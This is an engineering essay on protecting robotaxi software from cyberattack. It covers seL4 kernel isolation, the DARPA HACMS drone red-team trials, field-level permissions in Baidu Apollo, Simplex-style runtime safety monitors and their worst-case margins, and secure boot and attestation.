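Dividing a fleet among separate networks limits how many cars one break-in can reach. Engineers can also isolate the programs on a robotaxi's main computer, such as camera drivers, wireless networking, perception and planning, so that an attacker who takes over one doesn't automatically control the others. The most thorough tests of isolation on vehicles used two uncrewed aircraft.

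### How isolation works

Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in a camera driver, the program that collects images from a camera. In an ordinary operating system such as Linux, drivers usually run inside the kernel, the core program that controls the processor and memory, so the attacker would control the whole computer. Engineers can prevent this in four steps:

1. They move the driver out of the kernel and give it separate memory. Whenever the driver uses a memory address, the processor looks it up in a table made for that driver. The table has no entry for the planning program's memory, so the driver can't read or change it.
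2. They define every channel between programs. The driver writes images to one shared area of memory, which the perception program can only read.
3. They give each program only the access its job requires, a principle called least privilege. The driver needs the camera, its own memory and the shared area, but not the link to the command gateway.
4. They rely on the kernel to enforce these limits, because only the kernel can change the memory tables.

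The fourth step fails if the attacker can take over the kernel. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, notes that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. At the usual estimate of one to three bugs per thousand lines, they contain thousands of faults. A microkernel has fewer because it keeps only the functions that need full control of the processor and runs everything else, including drivers, as separate programs.

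seL4 is an open-source microkernel with about 10,000 lines of code. At the same rate it would have 10 to 30 bugs, and one might be enough for an attacker. Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in three commercial microkernels. The developers of seL4 therefore went further and proved mathematically that its code does what its specification says.

seL4 implements least privilege through capabilities. A capability combines a reference to one object, such as a channel or an area of memory, with a set of rights to use it. A program without a capability for the gateway link has no way to send anything over it. Engineers can also put a complete Linux system in a virtual machine, which seL4 confines like any other program, so they don't have to rewrite every old driver.

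Separate memory doesn't stop a compromised device driver from using up processor time and delaying the braking task. A newer version of seL4 can also limit how much processor time a component uses. In Heiser's example, a network driver gets at most 2 microseconds in every 10, which leaves at least 80% of the processor's time for other work.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

The central proof establishes functional correctness, meaning that the kernel's C code behaves exactly as specified. For some processors, a further proof extends this to the compiled program, so the guarantee holds even if the compiler is faulty or malicious.

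*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* names the two other proved properties that matter most for confinement: authority confinement and integrity. Authority confinement means that a component can never gain more access than the engineers' access policy predicts. Integrity means that a component can't modify data unless the policy allows it. Both properties cover every possible behaviour of the component, so they hold even when an attacker has arbitrary access to it.

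The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since it completed that proof in 2009. It has found defects in every class of unverified code, including startup code and assumptions about hardware. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs take for granted about 1,200 lines of startup code, about 340 lines of low-level assembly code and a correctly working processor. Four other conditions would be hard to meet on a robotaxi's main computer:

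- Some devices, such as network adapters, can write to memory directly without using the tables in step 1. The proofs assume that no device misuses this ability. Special hardware can restrict these devices, but seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists no verified version that takes it into account.
- The proofs apply to a single processor core, whereas powerful computers have many.
- The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing, so a program may be able to infer secrets from how long operations take.
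- Engineers must set up the access policy correctly. If they let the camera driver write to the planner's memory, the proofs still hold, but they no longer protect the planner.

The proofs also differ between processors. seL4's *Development Roadmap* lists the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm chips as complete and the confidentiality proof as still in progress. For 64-bit Intel chips, the list of verified configurations includes functional correctness but not integrity or support for virtual machines.

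*seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (seL4, 2026) reports a July fix for a flaw that let a program with enough capabilities crash the kernel on some 32-bit Arm chips. Every earlier version had the flaw, including verified ones, because the proofs assume that the code managing the processor's cache is correct. Systems built with the project's standard component tools were safe from this flaw because those tools don't hand out the necessary capabilities. A second flaw, in unverified Intel versions, let a malicious virtual machine and the program managing it run code inside the kernel.

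The Chinese carmaker NIO has used seL4 in production cars since 2024, according to Heiser, so the kernel is practical for cars. But a carmaker that runs it on many cores, with devices that write directly to memory, can't rely on the proofs alone.

### HACMS: a quadcopter and a helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme from 2012 to 2017. Its researchers tried to make vehicles resist attack by building the most important software with mathematical proofs. One team worked on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself but carries a safety pilot during tests.

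Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, describe an assumed attacker who knows everything about the vehicle, including its source code, but has no physical access to it. The programme also assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

A red team of professional penetration testers first attacked the original aircraft. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team compromised Little Bird within an hour.

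Each aircraft had a flight computer, which controlled its movement, and a mission computer, which communicated with the ground station and ran the camera. The engineers installed seL4 on the mission computers and confined the camera software to a Linux virtual machine. On the quadcopter, a single trusted component held the encryption keys and passed only authenticated commands to the flight computer. The team also rewrote much of the other code in Ivory, a programming language designed to prevent common memory errors.

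The red team then had six weeks to attack the rebuilt quadcopter wirelessly, using the design documents, source code and compiled programs, and failed. The team also had six weeks with Little Bird and couldn't break in, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. The engineers then gave the team control of the partition that ran Little Bird's camera, but the team couldn't reach any other system from there.

An April 2017 demonstration on the quadcopter showed the effect of confinement. On a version with a security flaw, attackers entered the camera's virtual machine over Wi-Fi, replaced the encryption keys and flew the aircraft away. On the secure version, they saw only blank memory where the keys had been. They then overloaded the virtual machine until it crashed, which cut off their access. The aircraft kept flying, and its operator restarted the camera software within seconds, according to Rockwell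 Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017).

In the first of two in-flight attacks on Little Bird that February, the attackers used a rigged USB device to introduce a virus through the data logger and try to disable the camera. The virus disabled the camera on the old software, but on the new software seL4 confined it to the data logger's partition.

The second attack simulated a supplier tampering with the camera software. In one flight mode, Little Bird circles the point the camera is aimed at, so Boeing made the software report a false point outside the permitted area. Isolation couldn't block this message, because the camera software had permission to report where the camera was pointing. A separate geofence program stopped the attack. It compared the helicopter's position and velocity with the permitted area, and made the helicopter circle before it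 could cross the boundary.

DARPA writes that two test pilots were at the controls during the in-flight test, whereas the engineers mention one safety pilot. The flight used attacks prepared in advance, so the six weeks on the ground are stronger evidence that the defences worked.

DARPA also goes too far in describing the attackers as "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera partition. Little Bird's mission computer ran virtual machines on an Intel chip, a combination that the seL4 proofs don't cover. Rockwell Collins excludes attacks on hardware defects, such as Rowhammer, in which a program accesses memory repeatedly to corrupt nearby data. An attacker confined to a partition might be able to try such an attack.

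The flight computers had weaker protection. Little Bird's flight computer ran a commercial operating system that had not been formally verified, which the engineers accepted because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world. The quadcopter's flight computer had no hardware to separate programs' memory, so the team relied on Ivory and code analysis to prevent errors.

In August 2021, DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON security convention to attack the quadcopter. They could break into the camera software, but none found a route from there to flight control, according to Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. The organisers had disabled the aircraft's ability to fly. The open invitation brought in new attackers, but they had far less time than the red team.

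### When the attacker is an authorised user

HACMS was designed to keep unauthorised people from commanding the aircraft. Cofer and colleagues explicitly assumed that an authorised user may issue any command, including one that would crash or destroy the aircraft. They thought it would be a mistake to limit in advance what a legitimate user could do with a military aircraft. They write that if an attacker takes over an authorised user's identity, "no straightforward mitigation is possible".

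A robotaxi company can't accept this assumption, because it has to plan for dishonest fleet operators and stolen passwords. It also has less reason to accept the assumption, since no fleet operator needs to be able to order a crash.

*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls both the ground station and some of the onboard software, such as the network drivers. This attacker can send harmful commands that are correctly formatted and authenticated. The HACMS design confines the drivers but lets these commands through. An existing command checker called DATUM can block them, but an attacker who controls the drivers may be able to route commands around it.

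The researchers combined the two defences. They used seL4 to run the network software and the flight control software in separate virtual machines. The network side can reach the flight control software only by placing messages in memory that both sides share, and DATUM checks each message before the flight control software receives it.

A parachute shows what the checker adds. ArduPilot, a widely used open-source flight control program, accepts a command to release the aircraft's parachute. Its documentation lists four conditions for doing so, but earlier research found that the program didn't enforce them, so an attacker could release the parachute during a climb. DATUM can enforce them by accepting the command only if

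motors armed, and flight mode neither flip nor acrobatic, and climb rate ≤ 0, and altitude > the set minimum.

This check applies even to commands with a valid signature from the ground station. Such a rule can also block a useful command. Amorim and colleagues note that a skilled operator might release the parachute early to avoid a head-on crash.

Other rules are harder to write. PX4, another flight control program, lets the ground station set a maximum pitch rate, which limits how fast the nose can tip up or down. The default is 220 degrees per second, but PX4 accepts values up to 1,800. In earlier research, a rate of 221 caused a crash when two other settings were high. Amorim and colleagues suggest capping the rate with a formula that multiplies weighted values of three other settings. One of those settings is zero by default, which would make the cap zero and cause the rule to reject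 even the default pitch rate. The formula is only an illustration, but it shows that a checker can reliably enforce a bad rule.

The researchers measured how much delay and memory each defence added in simulation:

| Setup | ArduPilot delay | ArduPilot memory | PX4 delay | PX4 memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux only | 3.4 ms | 39 MB | 1.0 ms | 90 MB |
| With seL4 isolation | 3.8 ms | 71 MB | 6.7 ms | 121 MB |
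| With isolation and DATUM | 4.1 ms | 85 MB | 6.9 ms | 135 MB |

The checker added only 0.25 milliseconds. Isolation added more, especially on PX4, where total delay rose almost sevenfold. The researchers attribute most of the overhead to the way the two virtual machines exchange data, and expect they could reduce it. Even the extra 5.9 milliseconds would be small for a car, which travels about 9 centimetres in that time at 15 metres per second.

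DATUM detected the parachute attack, the pitch-rate attack and a third that misused lists of waypoints. The researchers sent these commands directly to the checker, so the test shows that its rules worked but not how well the boundary would resist someone trying to break out of the network partition. They didn't use a real aircraft.

The trusted base also remains large. It includes the flight control software, the Linux system it runs on, DATUM and its rules, seL4, and the hardware. The threat model excludes attackers who find a flaw in the flight control software.

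### Excess permissions in Baidu's Apollo

Even well-separated programs may have more access than they need. Many driving systems use publish-subscribe messaging, in which one program publishes a message on a named topic and others subscribe to it. *AVGuardian* (Hong, Kloosterman and colleagues, 2020) examined this access in Apollo 5.0.

The researchers analysed the code automatically and found 581 cases of excessive permission. In 520 of them, a program received a message field, such as a speed or a position, that it never used. These unused fields made up 69% of all the fields that programs received. In the other 61 cases, a program had permission to change a field that it only needed to copy from another message.

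Some of these permissions were dangerous. The researchers simulated an attacker who controlled the satellite-positioning driver and changed a field that the driver should only have copied. Apollo then misjudged the position of a vehicle ahead and hit it. In another attack, a compromised lidar driver changed the stated size of the lidar data to zero, and Apollo could no longer detect any obstacles by lidar. Baidu's developers confirmed that the attacks were valid under the researchers' assumptions.

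AVGuardian enforces permissions for each message field. Before a message goes out, the middleware blanks the fields that the recipient doesn't need. If a program should only copy a field, the original sender signs it, and the final recipient checks the signature. A signed timestamp helps the recipient reject old data. These checks raised the average time from a position update to a driving command from 110 to 118 milliseconds, with a worst case of 138. At 15 metres per second, the vehicle travels 12 centimetres in the extra 8 milliseconds.

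The 581 cases come from one old version of Apollo, so they are weak evidence of how many exist in current systems. The defence also assumes that the attacker has compromised only one program. If the original sender is compromised too, it can sign false data.

Hong and colleagues built their prototype on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common middleware for robots. They assumed that developers had already secured it with SROS, an add-on that controls which topics each program can use. ROS 2, the successor to ROS, has security features that developers can switch on to authenticate programs, encrypt messages and enforce signed permission files. The permissions still apply to whole topics, so a program allowed to publish a message can change any field in it. ROS 2 access control can keep a camera driver from publishing braking commands, but it doesn't provide the field-level limits that AVGuardian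 added.

### What a compromised planner can still do

Isolation protects a car from a compromised camera driver because the camera driver does not need to send driving commands, but the planning software does. An attacker who controls the planner can use it to order the car to accelerate when a pedestrian is 40 metres ahead. The planner has permission to send that message, and the format and signature are valid, so the kernel delivers it as designed.

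A check outside the planner's control has to compare the command with the car's surroundings, much as Little Bird's geofence compared the helicopter's movement with the permitted area. Removing the planner's permission to send the command would leave the car unable to drive itself. A permission file also can't distinguish a dangerous use of the command from a harmless one on an empty road.

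## Safety monitors that do not trust the autonomy software

The usual way to check a planner from outside is the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller, which nobody can fully verify, with a much simpler backup. In a robotaxi, the complex controller is the autonomy software on the main computer, and the backup may be able to do little more than hold the lane and brake. A safety monitor reads the car's state at short intervals and applies a switching rule that determines which controller's commands reach the steering and brakes.

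*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The 777's main flight controller is complex and highly optimised, while a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

With this arrangement, engineers can change the autonomy software every week without proving each version safe. They need strong evidence only for the backup controller, the monitor and whatever those two rely on. But *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the backup controller and monitor run correctly in every control cycle. They therefore need their own hardware, or at least the kind of kernel isolation that protected Little Bird's mission computer.

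### Recoverable states

The switching rule is easy to get wrong. Suppose the monitor approves any command that won't cause a collision within the next second. A car is moving at 15 metres per second, 18 metres from a wall, and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. It needs 18.75 metres to stop, so it is certain to crash. But if the software commands a steady speed, the car will still be 3 metres from the wall after one second, so the monitor will approve the command. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same point in general terms and adds that looking further ahead doesn't fix the rule.

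The monitor should instead check that the car stays in a recoverable state, from which the backup controller can still avoid harm. Let R be the set of recoverable states, x the current state, and Δ the longest time that can pass before an override takes effect. Reach(x, Δ) is the set of all states the car could enter in that time, whatever the main computer sends and whatever other road users do within the range the engineers stated. The monitor may leave the autonomy software in control only if

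Reach(x, Δ) ⊆ R.

If this condition holds at one check, the car will still be recoverable when the next override can act. The monitor then either finds that the condition holds again or hands control to the backup controller in time. The argument works under arbitrary access because Reach includes the result of every possible command.

*SOTER* (2018), a programming framework for robots, proves a version of this result. The proof accounts for every command the untrusted controller can issue, but assumes nothing about the controller's code. SOTER looks two check periods ahead, so that the backup controller is certain to run before the robot can leave the recoverable states. It returns control to the untrusted controller only from a smaller, safer set of states, which prevents rapid switching between the two.

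### The price of a worst-case margin

Suppose the robotaxi is moving at 15 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The backup controller can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and up to 0.2 seconds pass before its override acts. If the engineers assume that the main computer will hold the speed steady, the monitor must intervene at

15 × 0.2 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 3 + 18.75 = 21.75 metres.

But an attacker may accelerate at 3 metres per second squared during those 0.2 seconds. The car then covers 3.06 metres and reaches 15.6 metres per second, so the monitor must intervene at

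3.06 + 15.6²/(2 × 6) = 3.06 + 20.28 = 23.34 metres.

A monitor that waited until 21.75 metres would let the car hit the obstacle at about 4.4 metres per second, or 10 mph.

The same calculation has to cover steering. If the attacker can produce a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the car moves only 0.1 metres in 0.2 seconds, but it is then drifting sideways at 1 metre per second. A backup controller that can only brake may not keep it in its lane.

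The extra margin causes needless braking, because the monitor has to allow for the worst command even when the planner is about to slow down. Suppose an uncompromised planner brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, behind a stationary car. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the monitor interrupts only planned stops within about 0.4 metres of that car. With a delay of one second, it interrupts any planned stop closer than 9 metres and turns it into an emergency stop. If the engineers had assumed constant speed, that distance would be 3 metres.

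Shortening the delay is therefore the most direct way to reduce needless braking, but a more precise calculation also helps. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) cites earlier work in which computing the reachable states during operation greatly enlarged the region where the main controller could remain active.

Engineers can also avoid needless stops by assuming that the untrusted software behaves better, but this weakens the guarantee. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor on a small rover in a corridor about two metres wide. They kept the safety zones at the rover's sides small because larger ones would have caused many false stops. They considered this safe because the rover's neural network never commands more than 1 metre per second. They then simulated an attack that doubled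 the network's commands. The rover finished the course without an emergency stop, but the doubled commands could exceed the limit that had justified the small side zones.

The same researchers balanced a pendulum with a monitor that checked its current state. They write that a guarantee requires checking the predicted next state, but they left out that check because the problem it prevents never occurred in their experiments. An attacker would look for a state that causes the problem.

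### What each design has to trust

The basic Simplex design trusts the backup controller, the monitor and the measurements both use. Later designs protect these parts better or remove some of them from the trusted base.

*S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) puts the backup controller and the monitor on a separate programmable chip, where an attacker with full administrative control of the main computer could not change them. The monitor can also detect malware by timing the control software. Simple control software takes almost the same time in every cycle, so added instructions show up as a delay.

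Researchers tested the timing check on a controller that kept a pendulum upright on a moving cart. The controller's code normally took 4.8 to 5.4 microseconds per cycle, and the chip raised an alarm if a cycle fell outside 4.6 to 5.7 microseconds. To imitate malware, the researchers inserted loops of extra arithmetic, and even the shortest loop pushed the running time outside its normal range. The timing check could detect an intrusion within 5.7 microseconds. A monitor that tracked only the pendulum needed five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds, to react to a command meant to topple it.

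The timing check is poorly suited to a robotaxi's main computer, because the neural networks it runs have highly variable running times. The check would also miss the altered braking figure in the supply-chain example, since a different number takes no longer to process. In this prototype, the main computer sends the signals that mark the start and end of each cycle, so an attacker with arbitrary access could send them on schedule. The safety guarantee still holds if the timing check fails, because it comes from the backup controller and the switching rule.

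S3A still needs a backup controller that engineers have proved safe, which is difficult for vehicles with complicated dynamics. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove that requirement by checking both controllers during operation:

1. The main controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller extends it into a complete plan that ends in a permanently safe condition, such as a car parked at the roadside.
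3. The monitor simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the monitor stores it and sends its first command to the vehicle.
4. If the plan is unsafe or arrives late, the monitor continues with the last plan it approved.

The researchers prove that the vehicle stays safe whatever either controller does, provided it starts with a safe plan and the monitor is correct. The monitor also needs an accurate model of how the vehicle moves.

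Tests of the design used simulated F-16 fighters that flew towards one another from around a circle and had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. With three aircraft, a neural-network controller designed for two let the closest pair come within 175 feet. With the monitor, the closest distance was 1,602 feet in that test and 1,500.5 feet in a test with 15 aircraft.

A margin of half a foot is enough only if the monitor's predictions are almost perfect. A separate simulation of seven robots did include measurement errors and disturbances, and the check took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop. The aircraft were much harder to simulate. The software ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so one processor would need about 16 seconds to look a minute ahead for all 15, but the aircraft choose new commands every two seconds. Missing that deadline is safe because the monitor has a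 stored plan, but the main controller would rarely be in charge.

Both designs work only if the monitor already has the locations of obstacles, which leaves a large problem unsolved for cars. Jackson and colleagues consider perception more complicated and error-prone than control. They think a monitor should be simple enough to verify and should intervene only when necessary, while still catching the dangers that matter. They argue that a monitor with its own perception software can't do all of this. For example, a monitor that brakes when 10% of lidar points are close may stop the car in heavy snow, but one that waits for 90% will miss a motorcycle.

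Their alternative, Certified Control, makes the untrusted controller supply the evidence. To continue driving ahead, the controller must give the monitor a set of lidar points signed by the sensor. Each point shows that the path from the sensor to where the light reflected was clear. The monitor checks that the points span the lane, that the gaps between them are small enough, and that they all lie beyond the stopping distance. If so, no object both wider and taller than the gaps can be within the stopping distance. The controller can leave out points from scattered snowflakes, but leaving out those from a real obstacle creates a gap that the monitor will detect.

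The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The monitor let the car continue through confetti when the lane was clear. When they made the controller ignore the cables, the monitor rejected the controller's evidence. They also proved by hand that the monitor's 32 lines of code were correct. The controller had 2,162 lines, but all except 98 belonged to two general-purpose libraries, so comparing the totals exaggerates how much the design simplified the problem.

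The tests provide less evidence about attacks. The lidar system didn't include signatures, although a timing test showed that a sensor and monitor with a shared secret key could sign and verify 100 points in 1.4 milliseconds. A separate lane-detection system used signed and timestamped camera images. Its monitor stopped four malicious controllers, which sent false lane lines, altered images, old images or nothing. But the images came from a stored collection and no car was moving. The monitor also accepted images up to 0.8 seconds old. A car at 15 metres per second travels 12 metres in that time, which engineers would have to add to the stopping distance.

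The published design has another weakness if the attacker has arbitrary access, because the evidence that the controller submits includes the stopping distance, the lane edges and the largest permitted gap. The monitor has to set these values itself, or the attacker could submit false ones, such as a stopping distance of one metre.

| Design | Parts that an attacker may control | Parts that must work correctly |
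|---|---|---|
| S3A | The main computer, including its operating system | Monitor, backup controller, their chip, sensors and actuators |
| Black-Box Simplex | Both controllers | Monitor, vehicle model, sensors and actuators |
| Certified Control | Perception and planning software | Monitor, sensors, low-level control and actuators |

### Letting the monitor use the car's neural networks

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the monitor its own simple perception system. A conventional lidar program runs beside the car's neural networks and detects only whether an obstacle exists. It is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance x that is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. Engineers can use this guarantee to calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the monitor doesn't determine which lane an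 obstacle is in, so it also makes emergency stops for harmless ones.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) is designed to reduce these stops by letting the monitor and the autonomy software exchange information. The monitor uses the neural network's lane detection to check whether an obstacle is in the car's path. If the obstacle is in the next lane, the car eases off the accelerator instead of braking. The monitor can also send the planner the obstacle's location so that the planner can propose a better route, which the monitor then checks.

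The researchers tested the lane information in a driving simulator, with a parked obstacle that they made the autonomy software miss. They ran each system ten times with the obstacle in the vehicle's lane and ten times with it in the next lane.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy software alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
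| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Replanning was tested separately, in another simulator, with the obstacle in the car's own lane. The car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs.

The improvement in completed routes is large, but the guarantee depends on working sensors, stationary obstacles and correct lane detection. Bansal and colleagues defend the reliance on lane detection by arguing that a car with wrong lane information is unsafe anyway. That is reasonable for accidental faults, but an attacker who controls the main computer can falsify obstacle and lane data together, and in this experiment both came from the same neural network. If the attacker shifts the reported lane edge, an obstacle straight ahead seems to be in the next lane, and the monitor won't brake.

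The paper's own formula shows how serious this is. If obstacle and lane detection both fail, the probability of a dangerous outcome is

f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃.

Here f₁ is the probability that the lane fault causes danger directly, f₂ is the probability that the missed obstacle does, and f₃ is the probability that the lane fault also misleads the monitor. An attacker would choose lane data that always misleads the monitor, so f₃ = 1. The formula then becomes f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂, which is the risk without a monitor.

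The replanning half of the design doesn't have this weakness, because the monitor checks each new route against its own rules. A robotaxi could use it and get lane edges from a map stored with the monitor.

### False sensor data

Even a perfect monitor will let the car hit an obstacle that its sensors don't report. The lidar malware described earlier edited data inside the sensor, so the sensor would have signed the false version. None of the three designs in the first table could detect this, because all of them trust the sensors.

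Nesti and colleagues connected a rover's lidar directly to the protected part of its computer, which then passed distances to the neural network. This stops compromised autonomy software from altering the data before it reaches the monitor, but it doesn't help if the lidar itself is compromised.

Jackson and colleagues suggest giving the monitor its own extra sensor, with the main computer only telling it where to look. To protect against a compromised supplier, this sensor should be a different type and come from a different company. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker who controls one of them can cause false stops but can't hide an obstacle. If the car instead has three sensors and brakes only when at least two report an obstacle, an attacker who controls one can't cause false stops or hide obstacles.

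These rules work only if the uncompromised sensors can detect the obstacle on their own. In the dark, for example, a camera may miss a pedestrian, leaving only the lidar and radar, neither of which can outvote the other. Engineers therefore have to test each sensor alone and limit the car's speed to what the remaining sensors can handle.

### A monitor from the same pipeline

If the same build server compiles the autonomy software and the monitor, an attacker who controls it can alter both. Suppose each has a 1% chance of being tampered with in a year. With fully separate build pipelines, the chance that both are tampered with is 0.01%. If one in ten successful attacks on the first pipeline also reaches the second, the chance rises to 0.1%, and with a single shared pipeline it is 1%.

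The attacker may not need to change the monitor's code. In the supply-chain example, the attacker set the planner's assumed braking deceleration to 8 metres per second squared on a wet road, where the car could manage only 5. If the monitor reads the same figure from a shared settings file, it will intervene 18.3 metres from an obstacle instead of the necessary 27.4. With the same 0.2-second delay and the same acceleration by the attacker, the car hits the obstacle at about 9.6 metres per second, or 21 mph.

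Separation is more practical for a monitor than for most software, because a monitor does little and seldom needs new features. Mohan and colleagues expect engineers to upgrade the complex controller and leave the safety logic unchanged, perhaps on a chip that nobody can reprogram. They also assume no remote updates. A robotaxi company could come close to this by having a separate team build the monitor with a different compiler and signing keys, and by installing updates by hand at the depot. But flaws in the monitor would then take longer to fix.

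The monitor and the autonomy software also need separate hardware. Nesti and colleagues ran both parts of the rover's software on one chip, separated by a hypervisor, a program that keeps operating systems apart. This saves space and power, but a flaw in the hypervisor could expose both parts. In the camera test by Jackson and colleagues, the monitor and the malicious controller ran in containers on one machine, so they shared an operating system kernel.

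### Repeated forced stops

An attacker who can't cause a collision can still make the monitor stop the car repeatedly. Certified Control makes this especially easy, because the attacker only has to stop sending evidence. In a large enough fleet, the stopped cars could block streets, as in the Manhattan model. A stop can also be dangerous, for example on a freeway or a railway crossing.

A compromised main computer can always stop driving the car, and no monitor can completely prevent this, but engineers can influence where the car stops. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car's backup plan could steer it to the side of the road. The monitor's definition of a safe state would then have to exclude places such as railway crossings. That requires a trusted map and more sensing, which enlarge the trusted base.

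Engineers can also limit how many attempts the attacker gets. SOTER returns control automatically once the robot is safe again, which makes sense after an accidental fault but gives an attacker another try. On the rover, an operator had to acknowledge each full stop before the neural network could resume driving. A robotaxi could lock out the autonomy software after overriding it twice in a day, pull over using the backup controller, and wait for staff to restore the software.

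Waiting for the second override matters because a large fleet produces many false alarms. If 4,000 cars each drive 15 hours a day, with one false override per 1,000 hours of driving, the fleet will have 60 false overrides a day. If these are independent, a lockout after the first would strand about 60 cars a day, whereas a lockout after a second on the same day would strand about one car every two days.

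### Driving safely to the wrong place

A monitor enforces only the rules that engineers give it. Mohan and colleagues illustrate this with Stuxnet, malware that damaged industrial motors by running them alternately too fast and too slow. A monitor without a rule about motor speed would not have stopped the attack. Similarly, a monitor that only prevents collisions would let a robotaxi carry a passenger to the wrong address.

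Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, made the planner in a highway simulator skip required checkpoints, enter restricted areas, or waste so much of its budget that it couldn't finish the trip. A Simplex monitor for driving safety detected none of these faults in 108 runs. The car completed its mission in 44% of them, the same rate as with no monitor.

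The proposed monitor also predicts whether the mission will remain possible, and rejects commands that would make it fail. This raised the success rate to 73% and reduced violations of restricted areas from 31% to 15%. In all 30 failed runs, the fallback controller had taken over but couldn't save the mission, and in 24 of them driving safety also failed. The monitor therefore didn't keep the car in a recoverable state. It detected a mission fault in only 59% of runs, and an attacker could choose faults that it misses.

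Mission rules can also block harmless commands. When the monitor looked four steps ahead, it rejected 8% of them. That figure is uncertain. Every success rate in the same test is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests as few as six runs per setting.

A robotaxi's monitor could at least check the destination. It would need to receive the trip and a list of closed areas without relying on the main computer, and estimate the car's position itself. Satellite positioning is accurate enough to show that a car is in the wrong part of the city. This check would catch a compromised planner, but not a dishonest fleet operator who sends the monitor a false destination.

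Engineers can't list every possible harm in advance. A stop button wired directly to the monitor would let passengers stop the car when they see a danger that no rule covers. Nobody can press the button in an empty car, so the operator also needs a way to send the monitor a stop command that doesn't pass through the main computer.

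## Checking what is running and restoring it

A safety monitor can stop a robotaxi whose main computer is misbehaving, but the car then stays at the roadside until someone finds out what the computer is running and restores clean software. Secure boot, hardware security modules (HSMs) and attestation work together to check that the software matches a version the company approved. They can't show that the approved version is harmless, so the altered braking figure in the supply-chain example would pass every check.

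### From the first instruction to an outside check

When the main computer starts, the chain works as follows:

1. Each program has the signature on the next one checked before running it, as in Cruise's secure boot. The first program is in read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture, and the HSM makes the checks with a public key that the main processor can't replace.
2. If a signature is invalid, the computer refuses to run that program. It can stay off or load a spare copy.
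3. Each stage can also record a digest of the next program before running it.
4. Another computer can later ask for that record. It sends a random number, and the HSM signs the number together with the record. This is attestation, and the random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer.

The record is a chain of digests, like the tamper-evident log, so the other computer only has to compare the final value with the approved one.

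Medam and Bruce find that carmakers mostly use signature checks because their timing is predictable, while recorded measurements are more common in general-purpose computers. There is good reason to use both in a robotaxi, because refusing to start is a reasonable response at the depot but doesn't help once the car is moving. With attestation, the command gateway could detect a mismatch on the road, stop accepting the main computer's commands and let the backup controller stop the car.

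Attestation at startup provides little evidence about what happens afterwards. An attacker who exploits a flaw an hour later can change a program in memory without changing the recorded digest. Some systems therefore repeat their measurements, but each measurement still becomes less reliable as time passes before the next one.

In *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) measured how the age of attestation evidence affects a roadside unit that gives emergency vehicles a green light. They used real attestation hardware and simulated vehicles. The unit renewed its evidence every 2 seconds, in which time a vehicle at 110 km/h travels 61 metres. For a decision to arrive in time, the vehicle had to make its request at least 17 metres away if the evidence was fresh, and at least 78 metres away if it was already 2 seconds old.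 These distances depend on the researchers' rule that evidence may be no older than the time left for the decision.

The unit also checked itself, because its measuring program, the verifier and the program that acted on the result all ran on one machine. Nikou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who took over the machine could ignore a bad result, and recommend moving the decision elsewhere. For the same reason, a robotaxi's gateway should check the main computer, which shouldn't be able to overrule the gateway.

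### Weak points around the security module

How well an HSM withstands a compromised main processor depends on how separate the two are. Medam and Bruce describe three common arrangements:

| Arrangement | Separation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated coprocessor | Its own processor core and memory | Higher cost, and a command interface that attackers can probe |
| Security island | Some memory or cryptographic circuits shared with the rest of the chip | A configuration mistake can open a path between the two sides |
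| Firmware-based module | A protected mode on a general-purpose processor | Relies on correct settings for shared hardware, especially early in startup |

An attacker may be able to get around the checks of even a well-separated module. If the main processor uses the module to check a file and then loads the file from ordinary storage, an attacker may be able to swap the file in between. An attacker may also be able to bypass or falsify the result on its way back to the main processor. Other mistakes that Medam and Bruce list include debugging ports left open in finished cars, update details that nobody verifies, and one signing key shared by several product lines. They don't measure how common these mistakes are.

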